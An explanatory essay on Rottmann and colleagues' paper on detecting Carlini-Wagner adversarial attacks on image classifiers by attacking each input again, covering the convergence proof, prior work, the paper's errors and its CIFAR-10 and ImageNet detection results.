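# Detecting Iterative Adversarial Attacks via Counter Attack: the paper by Hanno Gottschalk and co-authors

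## The problem, the idea and the paper's history

*Detection of Iterative Adversarial Attacks via Counter Attack* (2023), by Matthias Rottmann, Kira Maag, Mathis Peyron, Nataša Krejić and Hanno Gottschalk, is about detecting whether someone has tampered with an image before a neural network classifies it. The detector attacks every incoming image itself and measures how much the image must change before the network classifies it differently. If a very small change is enough, the image is suspect. Others had the idea first, and this paper mainly adds a proof of why it works against one family of attacks.

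Gottschalk and Krejić are mathematicians. At the time of the preprints, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Maag worked in the School of Mathematics and Natural Sciences at the University of Wuppertal. Krejić was in the Faculty of Sciences at the University of Novi Sad, and Peyron was in the computing department of ENSEEIHT, an engineering school in Toulouse. Their article appeared in the *Journal of Optimization Theory and Applications*, which fits its approach of treating an attack on a classifier as an optimization problem and studying where the optimization ends up.

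### Attackers and defenders

An adversarial example, or attacked image, is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a classifier gives a different answer. The change can be too small for a person to see. A clean image is one that nobody has manipulated. Christian Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples in 2013. Worzyk and Kramer (2018), in *Properties of adv−1*, illustrate why they matter for safety-critical systems with an attack that made a street-sign classifier classify a stop sign as a speed-limit sign.

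An attack is targeted if the attacker picks the wrong answer in advance, and untargeted if any wrong answer will do. Attackers also differ in how they measure the size of a change, usually with one of the ℓp norms: ℓ0 counts the changed entries, ℓ2 is ordinary distance, and ℓ∞ is the largest single change. An attack that keeps ℓ0 small changes few pixels, but it changes each of them as much as it can, which leaves spikes that are easy to spot. Attacks that keep ℓ2 or ℓ∞ small are very hard to see.

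A white-box attacker has the network's parameters and can therefore compute in which direction to change each pixel. A black-box attacker lacks them and typically can only send in inputs and see the outputs. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, for instance of the system's design but not the trained weights. The usual definition of "white box" also includes knowledge of any defenses, but an attacker may well have the weights without knowing that a detector is running in front of the network. An attacker who knows about the detector and plans around it is called an adaptive attacker.

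One of the two broad options for defenders is to harden the classifier, which means changing or retraining it so that small changes to the input no longer alter the output. Adversarial training adds attacked images, with their correct labels, to the training data. Defensive distillation uses one extra round of training. Distillation fails against the attack discussed below, and Rottmann and colleagues judge that most hardening methods cannot deal with iterative attacks like it.

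The other option is to leave the classifier alone and add a test that sorts incoming images into attacked and clean. This is easier to add to an existing system, but somebody still has to decide what the system should do with a flagged image. Of the many such tests, some compress or filter the image, some look at statistics from the network's inner layers, and some measure how far the image lies from a learned model of natural images. A large group adds random noise and checks how the output changes, because attacked images tend to change class more easily than clean ones. The counter attack is similar to these noise tests, but it replaces the random noise with a change in the direction that most disrupts the output.

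### The Carlini-Wagner attack

Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner published their attack, CW for short, in 2016. Write a clean image x₀ as a list of n numbers between 0 and 1, and let κ(x) stand for the class that the network assigns to an image x. The attacker wants to solve this problem:

minimize dist(x₀, x) subject to κ(x) ≠ κ(x₀), with x in [0,1]ⁿ.

The task is to find the nearest image that the classifier assigns to a different class. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the assigned class changes, so a perfect solution would lie at that boundary.

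A computer cannot attack the problem in this form with the usual tools, because the class changes in a jump and a jump has no slope to follow. Carlini and Wagner therefore replaced the condition with a penalty. In the ℓ2 version that the proof covers, the attack minimizes

F(x) = dist(x₀, x)² + A·f(x), where f(x) = max{ Z_t(x) − max_{i≠t} Z_i(x), 0 }.

Here t is the original class and Z_i(x) is the network's raw score for class i, before the final step (softmax) turns scores into probabilities. So f is the margin by which the original class's score exceeds the highest other score, or zero if it doesn't exceed it. The constant A sets how much weight f gets relative to the distance.

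One can do the sums by hand for an image with a single pixel. In this example, the clean image is at 0, the boundary is at 1, and the lead shrinks steadily, so f(x) = 1 − x before the boundary and 0 beyond it. With A = 10, F(x) = x² + 10(1 − x) before the boundary. Its slope there, 2x − 10, is negative, so a method that moves downhill heads towards the boundary. Past the boundary, F(x) = x², which has a positive slope, so the method moves back towards x = 1.

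With A = 1 the same attack fails. The slope before the boundary is then 2x − 1, which reaches zero at x = 0.5, so the attack stops halfway without changing the class. A therefore has to be large enough, and Carlini and Wagner use a binary search to find a value at which the class almost always changes.

The floor at zero matters for the detector because moving an image deeper into the wrong class doesn't lower F any further, but does increase the distance term. A successful attack that runs for k steps of decreasing size therefore tends to leave an image xₖ only just past the boundary.

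### Attacking the image again

Suppose a defender receives an image and does not know whether it has already been attacked. The defender runs a CW attack on it and records how far the attack moves the image. This is the counter attack, as opposed to the primary attack that an attacker may have run earlier. The defender uses only the distance, not the resulting image.

In the one-pixel example, an attacked image might sit at 1.01. A push of a little over 0.01 takes it back across the boundary, while a clean image at 0 has to travel the full distance of 1. With xₖ,ⱼ for the image after j steps of the counter attack, the expectation is

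dist(xₖ, xₖ,ⱼ) ≪ dist(x₀, xₖ).

The defender sets a threshold and flags whatever falls below it. The detector needs no model of natural images, but it needs full access to the network, which the defender normally has.

There is something pleasing about the mechanism, since the attacker's economy is exactly what gives the attack away. An attacker who keeps iterating to shave the last bit off the change ends up closer to the boundary and easier to catch. Rottmann and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the separation between the two sets of distances becomes perfect in the limit, and on standard image collections they report AUROC values of up to 99.73%. (AUROC here is the probability that a random attacked image gets a smaller counter-attack distance than a random clean one.)

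The intuition has two weaknesses. First, clean images usually lie farther from the boundary than attacked ones, but some lie close to it, and the detector cannot tell these from attacked images by distance alone. Second, the argument assumes an attacker who minimizes the perturbation. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an older and simpler attack, takes one step of a fixed size and may land well beyond the boundary. Rottmann and colleagues concede that their reasoning may not apply to such attacks.

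### Who had the idea first

In 2018, Nils Worzyk and Oliver Kramer of the University of Oldenburg published two papers on attacking images that had already been attacked, including *Adversarials⁻¹: Defending by Attacking*. Worzyk, Niewerth and Kramer later described its method in *Adversarials−1 in Speech Recognition* (2020) as having two stages. The defender first attacks the unknown input with a known attack and uses the difference between the two versions to decide whether the input was already manipulated. If it was, the defender uses an untargeted attack to push it over the nearest decision boundary, in the hope that the original class is on the other side. The 2020 paper applied the first stage to recordings of ten spoken words, and its best detectors distinguished attacked from clean inputs with 99.85% accuracy.

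The companion paper, *Properties of adv−1*, has the more informative data. Worzyk and Kramer made 1,000 attacked images with each of five attacks, then attacked every image again with each of the five. They did this on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small color pictures in ten classes) and a sample of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, leaving out one attack on ImageNet because it needed too much computation. For each second attack, they recorded the ℓ2 distance in input space and whether the image returned to its true class.

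For most pairs of attacks, the second move was shorter on average than the first, so Worzyk and Kramer concluded that a usable threshold should exist. That is slightly optimistic, because they compared confidence intervals for the means, and two groups can have clearly different means even when many of their individual values overlap.

When CW served as both first and second attack, 99.6% of the MNIST images returned to their true class, as did 97.7% on CIFAR-10 and 96.6% on ImageNet. With the basic iterative method (BIM), which repeats small FGSM-type steps, only 15.5% of images returned on MNIST and 0.26% on CIFAR-10, averaged over the second attacks. BIM's distances were also the hardest to separate. Worzyk and Kramer remarked that it was odd that CW, the attack with the smallest changes, was the easiest to undo, but they did not pursue the question.

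Distance from the decision boundary would explain this. CW stops just past the boundary, so a small push returns the image to its original class. Standard BIM uses a fixed budget and doesn't stop early. FGSM also fits, since Worzyk and Kramer had modified it to look for the smallest step that worked. This made it a kind of minimizing attack, and on MNIST its images returned to their original class nearly as often as those from CW. These results are consistent with the explanation but don't prove it.

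Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Detection by Attack*, arrived at a similar scheme, which they called an undercover attack and applied to text as well as images. They measured the change in the probabilities the network assigns to the classes (its softmax output), rather than distance in the input, as Worzyk and Kramer had done. Their method also requires more training, because they first retrain the classifier with attacked samples mixed in and then train a second, small network to detect whether an input has been attacked. They reported an average detection accuracy of 95.66% against attackers unaware of the detector, and an attack success rate of 2.10% for attackers who knew about it.

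Hu, Yu and colleagues (2019) had already looked for signs of tampering in how hard it is to find adversarial directions around an image, and *Attack as Defense* (2021) presented another detector that distinguishes attacked inputs from clean ones by their robustness. The direct forerunners are Worzyk and Kramer's two papers and *Detection by Attack*. All three showed empirically that a second attack behaves differently on attacked inputs, but none proved a theorem establishing when it must.

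### How the claims changed

Rottmann, Peyron, Krejić and Gottschalk did not know all of this when they began. Their first version, Rottmann, Peyron and colleagues (2020), is dated 28 September 2020 and presents the counter attack as "a novel approach". It mentions *Detection by Attack*, which they had come across while finishing the manuscript, but not Worzyk and Kramer.

In the abstract, Rottmann and colleagues also claim that their results "distinctly" surpass the known detection rates for CW attacks. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the manuscript. Their survey of earlier detectors lists AUROC values of up to 99%, compared with their own best result of 99.73%, and in the conclusion they say only that their results are "in range of state-of-the-art results". They also acknowledge there that Zhou and colleagues achieved better accuracy on CIFAR-10, though with a much stronger underlying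 network. On the theoretical side, they outline a proof and leave a full formal one to future work.

In March 2021 Rottmann and colleagues posted a revision under the same title, with Maag as a new co-author. It credits Worzyk and Kramer with the idea, describes Zhou and colleagues as having re-invented it, and places the detection rates in "the upper part of the spectrum". The claim of novelty moved from the method to the mathematics, but the table of AUROC values for the two image collections is identical in both versions. The revision also adds experiments on a two-dimensional toy problem, small enough to check the assumptions of the proof directly.

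When Rottmann and colleagues added credit to Worzyk and Kramer, they mistakenly wrote that the pair's results were limited to MNIST and that nobody had yet tried counter attacks on ImageNet. Worzyk and Kramer's *Properties of adv−1* also reports results for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The 2023 article repeats the remark about MNIST. Those earlier experiments are part of the independent evidence for the method.

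The 38-page journal article fills in the proof. Much of the extra work concerns stationary points, where no available direction improves the attack's objective to first order. The proof requires these points to be isolated from one another, so that the attack settles on a single point. The 2020 preprint said that one could show this "with moderate effort". The 2021 revision gave a proof for images whose pixel values all lie strictly between 0 and 1. The 2023 article extends it to images with pixel values of exactly 0 or 1, and adds the missing part of the proof, that a successful attack stays close to the decision boundary once its steps are small enough.

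## Why a second attack exposes the first: the proof

Rottmann and colleagues prove that a successful CW attack converges to a point x* on the decision boundary. A counter attack that starts near x* stays near it, so the counter-attack distances of attacked images shrink to zero, while those of clean images do not. All distances below are ℓ2, and |v| is the length of a vector v.

### A network made of flat pieces

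The proof relies on networks with ReLU units being piecewise affine. A ReLU unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so for any given image each unit is either on or off. For a fixed on-off pattern, every class score is an affine function of the image, meaning a constant plus a fixed multiple of each pixel value. The images that share a pattern fill a polytope, a region with flat sides. A network with M hidden units has at most 2^M patterns, so finitely many polytopes cover all possible images. Convolutions and max pooling preserve this structure, but smooth units such as tanh do not.

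The margin f, the lead of the original class over its closest rival, is therefore affine on each piece, with a constant gradient g there. (Some polytopes need splitting further, according to which class comes second.) The decision boundary, where f is zero, consists of flat facets. Each facet is perpendicular to the gradient g of its piece, because f is constant along the facet.

Where pieces meet, f has a kink and no single gradient. The proof uses the Clarke generalized gradient instead, which is the set of all weighted averages of the gradients on the adjoining pieces. At the decision boundary one of those gradients is zero, because f is flat on the far side. A point x* on the boundary is stationary if some weighted average exactly cancels the pull of the distance term:

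A(λ₁g₁ + … + λₛgₛ) = 2(x₀ − x*), with all λᵢ ≥ 0 and λ₁ + … + λₛ ≤ 1.

At the edge of the pixel range, the equation has extra terms for the limits 0 and 1. If x* lies on a single facet, x₀ − x* must be parallel to g, so x* is the foot of the perpendicular from the clean image. Two images with n pixel values are at most √n apart, so by the same equation A ≥ 2√n/c is large enough on a single facet, where c is the smallest gradient length among the pieces that touch the boundary. In the one-pixel example, n and c are both 1, so A = 10 meets the condition A ≥ 2 but A = 1 does not.

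### Where the primary attack ends

The proof covers a version of the attack in which each step moves the image against the gradient of F with step size αₖ, then resets any pixel value outside [0,1] to the nearest allowed value. The step sizes shrink to zero. Their sum is infinite, so the attack can move the image as far as necessary, but the sum of their squares is finite. The sequence 1, 1/2, 1/3, … satisfies both conditions.

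It isn't obvious that such a method converges on a function with kinks. Rottmann and colleagues take the convergence result they need from Zavriev and Solodov (1999), *Error stability properties of generalized gradient-type algorithms*. Davis, Drusvyatskiy and colleagues (2018) proved more generally, in *Stochastic subgradient method converges on tame functions*, that with step sizes of this kind every limit point of a bounded sequence is stationary, for a class of functions that includes ReLU networks. *Deep Learning as the Disciplined Construction of Tame Objects* (2025) goes through the proof for the case without random noise, which applies here because the attack computes its gradients exactly.

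Theorem 2.1 of the 2023 article shows that the stationary points are isolated, which rules out the remaining possibility that the attack drifts forever along a curve of them. Suppose two stationary points, x* and x̃, lie on the boundary and touch the same pieces. Subtracting one stationarity equation from the other gives 2(x̃ − x*) as a linear combination of the gradients g₁, …, gₛ. Since f is zero at both points, the line between them runs along the boundary and is perpendicular to every gradient. A vector that is both a combination of the gradients and perpendicular to all of them has length zero, so the two points are the same.

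Each combination of pieces therefore has at most one stationary point on the boundary, and there are finitely many combinations. The attack's steps shrink to zero, so it cannot keep jumping between separate points and converges to one of them (Theorem 2.2).

This point must lie on the boundary (Lemma 2.3). As in the one-pixel example, the attack turns back once it crosses the boundary, and a large A keeps it from stopping just before the boundary. The edge of the pixel range doesn't stop it on the way back either, since x₀ lies inside the range.

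The result covers only successful attacks, which Rottmann and colleagues define as those that visit another class infinitely often. The theorem excludes an attack that eventually stays in the original class, but such an attack has also failed to fool the classifier. The detector only requires x* to be on the boundary, not to be the nearest point of it, so the result also covers a clumsy attack that ends at a distant boundary point.

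### How far the counter attack can stray

The counter attack starts at xₖ, the final image of the primary attack. Its penalty f₂ is the lead of the wrong class, the one that the classifier now assigns. The defender minimizes

dist(xₖ, x)² + B·f₂(x)

and stops as soon as the class changes. Suppose xₖ is within ε of x*, where ε is so small that a ball of radius 3ε around x* contains only pieces that touch x* themselves. Theorem 2.3 states that, with a suitable B and small enough steps, the counter attack never leaves this ball.

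Consider an image x in the outer shell of the ball, between 2ε and 3ε from x*. The next step subtracts αG, where G = 2(x − xₖ) + B·g and g is now the gradient of f₂. The squared distance to x* falls by

|x − x*|² − |x − αG − x*|² = 2α G·(x − x*) − α²|G|².

If this is positive, the step has brought the image closer to x*.

The penalty part of G always helps. On the piece that contains both x and x*, f₂ is affine, positive at x and zero at x*, so g·(x − x*) = f₂(x) > 0. The distance part pulls x back towards xₖ, which is roughly the direction of x* because the two lie close together. Let θ be the angle at x between the directions to xₖ and to x*. The image x is between 2ε and 3ε from x*, and hence between ε and 4ε from xₖ. The law of cosines then gives

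cos θ = (|xₖ − x|² + |x* − x|² − |x* − xₖ|²) / (2|xₖ − x||x* − x|) ≥ (ε² + 4ε² − ε²) / (2·4ε·3ε) = 1/6.

This bound is loose because it allows angles of up to about 80 degrees. The true angle never exceeds 30 degrees, since xₖ lies in a ball of radius ε seen from at least 2ε away. But 1/6 is enough, and it gives G·(x − x*) > 2·ε·2ε·(1/6) = 2ε²/3.

The remaining term needs an upper limit on the length of G. Let c and C be the smallest and largest gradient lengths of f₂ on the pieces that touch the boundary, and set B = 8ε/c. Then |G| is at most 8ε + 8εC/c = 8ε(1 + C/c), and each step reduces the squared distance to x* by at least

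(4/3)αε² − 64α²ε²(1 + C/c)².

This is positive if α < 1/(48(1 + C/c)²). The 2021 preprint and the 2023 article both give the limit as 1/(16(1 + C/c)²), three times what follows from the inequality. The theorem is unaffected because it requires only sufficiently small steps. The printed limit is also valid, although the printed derivation doesn't establish it. The numerator in the cosine formula equals 2(x − xₖ)·(x − x*), so G·(x − x*) exceeds 4ε² rather than just 2ε²/3, and the limit rises to 1/(8(1 + C/c)²).

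If x is within 2ε of x*, a step shorter than ε cannot take it out of the ball, and keeping the step that short requires a weaker limit on α. So the counter attack stays inside the ball.

Theorem 2.3 proves that the counter attack stays inside the ball, but not that it crosses the boundary. The final theorem uses the first image of the counter attack that lies in a different class, so it assumes that one exists. Rottmann and colleagues nearly supply the missing argument in the 2021 preprint, where they explain the choice of B. Inside the ball, the distance term pulls with a strength below 8ε, while the penalty pulls with a strength of at least Bc = 8ε. If B is slightly larger than 8ε/c, every step on a single flat facet therefore reduces the lead of the wrong class by at least a fixed multiple of the step size α. The step sizes sum to infinity, so the lead reaches zero after finitely many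 steps. Where several facets meet, neighboring gradients can partly cancel, and neither version covers that case. The gap does not affect the conclusion that the distance is small, because a counter attack that stays in the ball has moved very little whether or not it crosses the boundary.

The bound on the distance follows from the triangle inequality. The only condition on ε so far is that it exceeds dist(xₖ, x*) and is small enough for the geometry to hold, so one can choose it to be less than twice dist(xₖ, x*). Every image xₖ,ⱼ of the counter attack is within 3ε of x*, and x* is within ε of xₖ. Hence

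dist(xₖ, xₖ,ⱼ) ≤ 4ε < 8·dist(xₖ, x*).

The 8 is a convenience. With ε only just above dist(xₖ, x*), the same argument gives a factor close to 4.

### From distances to AUROC

As the primary attack runs longer, xₖ converges to x* and the bound on the counter-attack distance goes to zero. But to change the class of a clean image, an attack has to move it at least as far as the nearest image of another class, however many steps the attack takes. This distance is positive with probability 1 if clean images have a continuous distribution and the decision boundary has no volume.

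Lemma 2.4 turns this into a statement about AUROC, which one can write as an average over clean images:

AUROC = ∫ P(attacked distance ≤ τ) dP_clean(τ).

For each clean distance τ, the integrand is the probability that a random attacked image has a distance of at most τ. For any fixed τ above zero, this probability tends to 1 as k grows. Since it never exceeds 1, the dominated convergence theorem allows the limit to be taken inside the average, so AUROC tends to 1. Clean images close to the boundary do not change this limit, because attacked images eventually come even closer. Some overlap can remain after any finite number of steps.

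Theorem 2.4 applies the lemma to the two attacks, using the distance of the primary attack for the clean images. It has a notation error. Lemma 2.4 puts the smaller distances, those of the attacked images, as the first argument of AUROC, but Theorem 2.4 puts them second. Under the article's definition, the expression in the theorem would therefore tend to 0 instead of 1. The error probably comes from an appendix to the 2021 preprint, which defines AUROC with its arguments in the opposite order. The intended meaning is clear, and the proof is sound on this point.

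### A worked example with two pixels

In a two-pixel example, the boundary is the straight line where the first pixel equals 0.6. The clean image is (0.2, 0.5), which is 0.4 from the boundary. The primary attack moves toward x* = (0.6, 0.5) and stops at (0.601, 0.5), which is 0.001 past the boundary. If the scores change at a rate of 1 per unit of distance, c and C are both 1.

Under the bound, the counter attack moves the attacked image at most 8 × 0.001 = 0.008. The clean image must move at least 0.4 to change class, so any threshold between 0.008 and 0.4 separates the two.

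In practice, the counter attack moves much less than the bound allows. For ε = 0.0019, the proof uses B = 8ε/c = 0.0152 and requires α to be below 1/192, or about 0.0052. With α fixed at 0.005, the counter attack crosses the boundary on its fifteenth step, after moving 0.0011.

The same B would not work on the clean image. The counter attack would minimize d² + 0.0152(0.4 − d), where d is the distance from its starting point. This is smallest at d = 0.0076, so the attack would stop there, far short of the boundary, and a defender who recorded the distance without checking the class would flag a clean image as attacked. To cross from 0.4 away, B has to be above 0.8. The proof also works with a larger B, but only with much smaller steps. For B = 3, even the sharper version of the inequality limits α to about 0.000003, and the counter attack would then need roughly 50,000 steps to reach the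 boundary from the clean image.

A defender who doesn't know whether an image is clean therefore cannot simply use the proof's B. The defender can avoid this problem by choosing B for each image with a binary search, as long as only counter attacks that change the class are counted.

### What the proof assumes

| Assumption | Can a defender check it? |
|---|---|
| The network is piecewise affine | Yes, from its architecture |
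| The attacker minimizes ℓ2 distance (p = 2), with a large enough A and shrinking steps | No, the attacker decides this |
| The primary attack has come close to x* | No, since the defender does not know x* |
| The gradients of the pieces meeting at x* are linearly independent, or span the whole space | Not at x* itself |
| No polytope borders lie along the decision boundary | In principle from the weights, but a large network has too many polytopes |
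| f₂ has no zero gradients on the pieces around x* | Partly, along the path of the counter attack |
| B and α suit ε, c and C | Not ε, and c and C only for very small networks |

Rottmann and colleagues defend the geometric assumptions as generic. Training starts from random weights and proceeds in random order, so an exact coincidence, such as a polytope border lying along the decision boundary, is very unlikely. This argument is reasonable for the borders but less so for linear independence. Where two polytope borders cross on the decision boundary, four pieces meet, and their gradients can differ only in the two directions perpendicular to the crossing. The four gradients lie in a space of at most three dimensions, so they can't be independent, and in an image with more than three pixel values they don't span the whole space. An attack could well end at such a corner. But for points on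 the boundary, the assumption isn't needed to show that each combination of pieces has at most one stationary point.

The settings are hard to choose in practice because both B and the limit on α depend on gradient lengths across all the pieces at the boundary, and B also depends on the unknown ε. Rottmann and colleagues could compute these quantities for their two-dimensional toy problem, but they say computing the stationary points is prohibitive in higher dimensions.

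Real CW attacks also differ from the one in the proof. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, used Adam, an optimizer that adapts its step sizes, and replaced the pixel values with a smooth function of new variables to keep them in the allowed range. They also looked for the smallest penalty constant that worked, whereas the proof needs a large one. The difference in optimizer is probably minor, because Carlini and Wagner found that plain gradient descent, gradient descent with momentum and Adam all gave solutions of the same quality, though Adam reached them much faster. For the objective they chose, clipping the pixel values to the allowed range also worked about as well as the change of variables.

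Rounding matters more for the limit. The proof treats pixel values as real numbers, but a stored image normally has only 256 levels per value, so Carlini and Wagner round their results. This can shift each value by up to 1/510. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so rounding can move it by a Euclidean distance of up to about 0.11. If rounding spoils an attack, Carlini and Wagner adjust pixels one at a time until it works again. So however long the attacker iterates, the image that reaches the defender will generally not converge to x*, and the distance in the bound stops shrinking before it reaches zero.

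Under its assumptions, the theorem confirms that attackers who minimize harder are easier to detect, but it gives no detection rate for any finite number of steps. Davis and colleagues cite known convergence speeds for smooth functions and some functions with milder kinks, but for ReLU networks they prove only what happens in the limit. Experiments are therefore needed to measure how well a threshold separates the images after 1,000 steps.

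## Running the detector: settings, thresholds and results

Setting up and using the detector takes five steps:

1. Choose the norm in which the counter attack measures distance.
2. Take images that the classifier did not see in training and split them into two halves. Run a primary attack on one half and leave the other half clean.
3. Run the same counter attack on every image in both halves, and record how far each one moves before its class changes.
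4. Set a threshold that separates the two groups of distances.
5. In operation, run that counter attack on each incoming image, and flag the image if its distance is below the threshold.

The split keeps the test realistic. A defender who receives a suspicious image doesn't have the clean original to compare it with, so no photograph should appear in both groups.

In their main image tests, Rottmann and colleagues ran both attacks for 1,000 steps and found the penalty constants A and B by binary search between 0 and 10¹⁰. A defender also needs a rule for images whose class the counter attack fails to change.

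The CW attack has a confidence parameter η, which an attacker can raise to push images further into the wrong class. Rottmann and colleagues kept it at zero, in line with their theory, so their results don't cover an attacker who raises it. (They print the penalty with −η inside the maximum. The sign should be a plus, because with a minus the penalty would vanish before the image had changed class. At η = 0 this makes no difference.)

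### The two-moons test

Rottmann and colleagues checked the theorem on the two-moons data set, a standard toy problem in which points in a plane form two interlocking crescents, one per class. They trained a network with 8 hidden neurons on 2,000 points, and it classified 93.33% of 300 test points correctly. A network this size has at most 2⁸ = 256 on-off patterns, so mapping its polytopes is feasible.

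CleverHans, the attack library Gottschalk and his co-authors used, gave no easy access to the network's weights, so they mapped the borders indirectly by evaluating the network on a grid with a spacing of about 0.0001. To allow for the grid error, they set ε to the distance between xₖ and x* plus 0.0002. For the counter attack, they used the proof's B and its printed limit on the step size.

The 300 test points were split into two halves of 150. AUROC reached 100% as the primary attack ran longer, up to 2,048 steps. Whenever the primary attack ended within ε of x*, the counter attack ended within 3ε of it, as the theorem predicts. This held even for points where the surrounding ball extended into pieces that do not touch x*, a case the theorem doesn't cover. The primary attack was still moving slowly towards x* after 2,048 steps, so perfect separation on this sample did not require full convergence.

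The return rate, the share of attacked inputs that the counter attack sends back to their original predicted class, also tended to 100%. With only two classes, an input that leaves the wrong class must return to the original one, so the return rate here measures how often the counter attack crosses the boundary between them. The experiment supports the theorem's assumption that the counter attack crosses this boundary.

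But this tests the theorem more than the detector, because the experimenters set B using x*, which a defender would not know.

### CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

On real images, Rottmann and colleagues could not check whether the proof's assumptions held. The test that came closest to the proof used CleverHans on CIFAR-10, with a shrinking step size of 0.01 × 100/(100 + j) at step j, which meets the proof's conditions. The classifier had seven convolutional layers and a test accuracy of 78.55%. As with the two moons, both separation and return rates improved as the primary attack got longer. After 1,024 steps, only five attacked images did not return to their original class. Three of these stayed in the wrong class and two moved to a different wrong class.

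CleverHans offered the CW attack only for ℓ2, so for the other norms they switched to Carlini and Wagner's own code with its default settings, including the Adam optimizer. The CIFAR-10 classifier that came with this code had four convolutional and two dense layers. For ImageNet they used a pre-trained Inception network with 1,000 classes. Every primary attack and every counter attack in these tests changed the predicted class. The results with the same norm for both attacks were:

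| Data set | Norm | Images in each half | AUROC | Returned to original class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ0 | 5,000 | 91.86% | 4,994 (99.88%) |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 | 5,000 | 99.13% | 4,997 (99.94%) |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ | 1,000 | 96.29% | 995 (99.5%) |
| ImageNet | ℓ0 | 500 | 98.73% | 500 (100%) |
| ImageNet | ℓ2 | 500 | 96.04% | 486 (97.20%) |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞ | 500 | 95.61% | 488 (97.6%) |

The AUROC values for ℓ0 and ℓ2 on CIFAR-10 may come from fewer images than the table suggests. In the 2020 version, Rottmann and colleagues give two different values for each: 91.86% and 91.44% for ℓ0, and 99.13% and 99.12% for ℓ2. One caption in that version lists 1,000 clean and 1,000 attacked CIFAR-10 images, which would explain the differences. The two ℓ∞ values are identical, as they should be if both came from the same 1,000 clean and 1,000 attacked images.

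Rottmann and colleagues describe the loss of performance between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet as minor, which understates it for ℓ2. The CIFAR-10 AUROC of 99.13% means that the attacked image has the larger distance in 0.87% of random pairs of one clean and one attacked image. On ImageNet this happens in 3.96% of pairs, more than four times as often. For ℓ0 the share falls from 8.14% on CIFAR-10 to 1.27% on ImageNet. With only 500 ImageNet images in each half, sampling error alone can shift an AUROC near 96% by about one percentage point in either direction, so the ImageNet gap between ℓ2 and ℓ∞ is weak evidence of a real difference.

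### When attacker and defender use different norms

A defender usually doesn't know which norm the attacker minimized. This may not matter much, because for any change to an image with n values, the ℓ2 size is at least the ℓ∞ size and at most √n times as large. An image extremely close to the boundary in one of these norms is therefore close in the other. The guarantee is loose at realistic distances, since √n is about 55 for CIFAR-10. It also doesn't extend to ℓ0, because a very small change to every value has a very small ℓ2 size but the largest possible ℓ0 size.

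Rottmann and colleagues tried all nine combinations of norms on both data sets. This table follows the axis labels in their 2021 preprint, in which the rows are the counter attack and the columns the primary attack:

| Counter attack | CIFAR-10, ℓ0 primary | CIFAR-10, ℓ2 primary | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ primary | ImageNet, ℓ0 primary | ImageNet, ℓ2 primary | ImageNet, ℓ∞ primary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
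| ℓ0 | 91.86% | 99.62% | 99.64% | 98.73% | 99.30% | 99.73% |
| ℓ2 | 91.25% | 99.13% | 99.17% | 95.82% | 96.04% | 96.75% |
| ℓ∞ | 89.23% | 96.81% | 96.29% | 96.31% | 94.55% | 95.61% |

The best value is 99.73%, the figure quoted in the abstract. According to the table's labels, it belongs to an ℓ0 counter attack on ImageNet images altered by an ℓ∞ attack. But according to the accompanying text, each column shows how well one norm detects attacks, so the 99.73% would belong to an ℓ∞ counter attack on images altered by an ℓ0 attack.

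The 2020 version has the same conflict. In the captions of their graphs, Rottmann and colleagues assign detection to the rows, but in the caption of the summary table they assign it to the columns. The row reading is more likely to be correct, because the graphs came first and the table only collects their values.

Gottschalk and his co-authors also conclude that ℓ2 is the best norm, but neither way of reading the table clearly supports this. If the rows are the detectors, ℓ0 is the best detector for every primary attack on both data sets. If the columns are the detectors, ℓ∞ is best in four of the six comparisons, and ℓ2 and ℓ0 in one each. The evidence for ℓ2 is stronger when both attacks use the same norm, but only on CIFAR-10.

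However one reads the table, the detector still works when the norms don't match, since all 18 values lie between 89.23% and 99.73%. The weakest results all involve ℓ0 on CIFAR-10, where the first column never exceeds 92%. ℓ2 is still a reasonable default, because the theorem covers only that norm and Rottmann and colleagues found that it needed the least computation. Testing all three norms on one's own classifier is worthwhile if time allows.

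### Detecting an attack and undoing it

The high return rates suggest that a defender could also correct the classification by accepting the class in which the counter attack ends, as Worzyk and Kramer had proposed.

Rottmann and colleagues count an image as returned if it regains the class the network originally predicted, even if that class was wrong. The network in the CleverHans test misclassified about a fifth of clean images, so a perfect return rate would restore those mistakes too.

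Targeted attacks, which aim at a particular wrong class, are a bigger problem. They reduced the return rate for ℓ2 on CIFAR-10 from 99.94% to 73.32%. To see how this can happen, suppose a network classifies single-pixel images, assigning class A to values below 0.4, class B to values from 0.4 to 0.7, and class C to anything higher. The clean image is at 0.1. An untargeted attack stops at 0.401, and a push of just over 0.001 sends the image back to A. An attack that targets C has to cross B and stops at 0.701, so a push of just over 0.001 moves the image to B, not A.

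The detector flags both images because it only requires some boundary to be nearby, while recovering the original class requires that class to be on the other side of the boundary. At the reported rate, a system that used the counter attack to correct targeted attacks would fail more than a quarter of the time, even if it flagged every attack.

Detection was no worse for targeted attacks. In the 2020 version, Rottmann and colleagues report an AUROC of 99.40% for targeted attacks and 99.12% for untargeted ones, a small difference. They had expected an improvement because a targeted attack moves the image farther from its starting point, but that doesn't follow, since the detector never uses the length of the primary attack.

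### Choosing a threshold

AUROC summarizes all possible thresholds, but a working detector needs one. Rottmann and colleagues tried two rules on the CIFAR-10 distances, with the same norm for both attacks. One rule maximizes accuracy, the share of all images that the detector sorts correctly. The other maximizes

0.5 × recall + 0.25 × accuracy + 0.25 × precision,

where recall is the share of attacked images that the detector flags, and precision is the share of flagged images that are really attacked. The extra weight on recall favors catching attacks over avoiding false alarms. It produced these results:

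| Norm | Threshold | Attacked images caught | Clean images wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | 5.0126 | 4,723 of 5,000 (94.5%) | 761 of 5,000 (15.2%) |
| ℓ2 | 0.00891 | 4,817 of 5,000 (96.3%) | 208 of 5,000 (4.2%) |
| ℓ∞ | 0.0324 | 984 of 1,000 (98.4%) | 163 of 1,000 (16.3%) |

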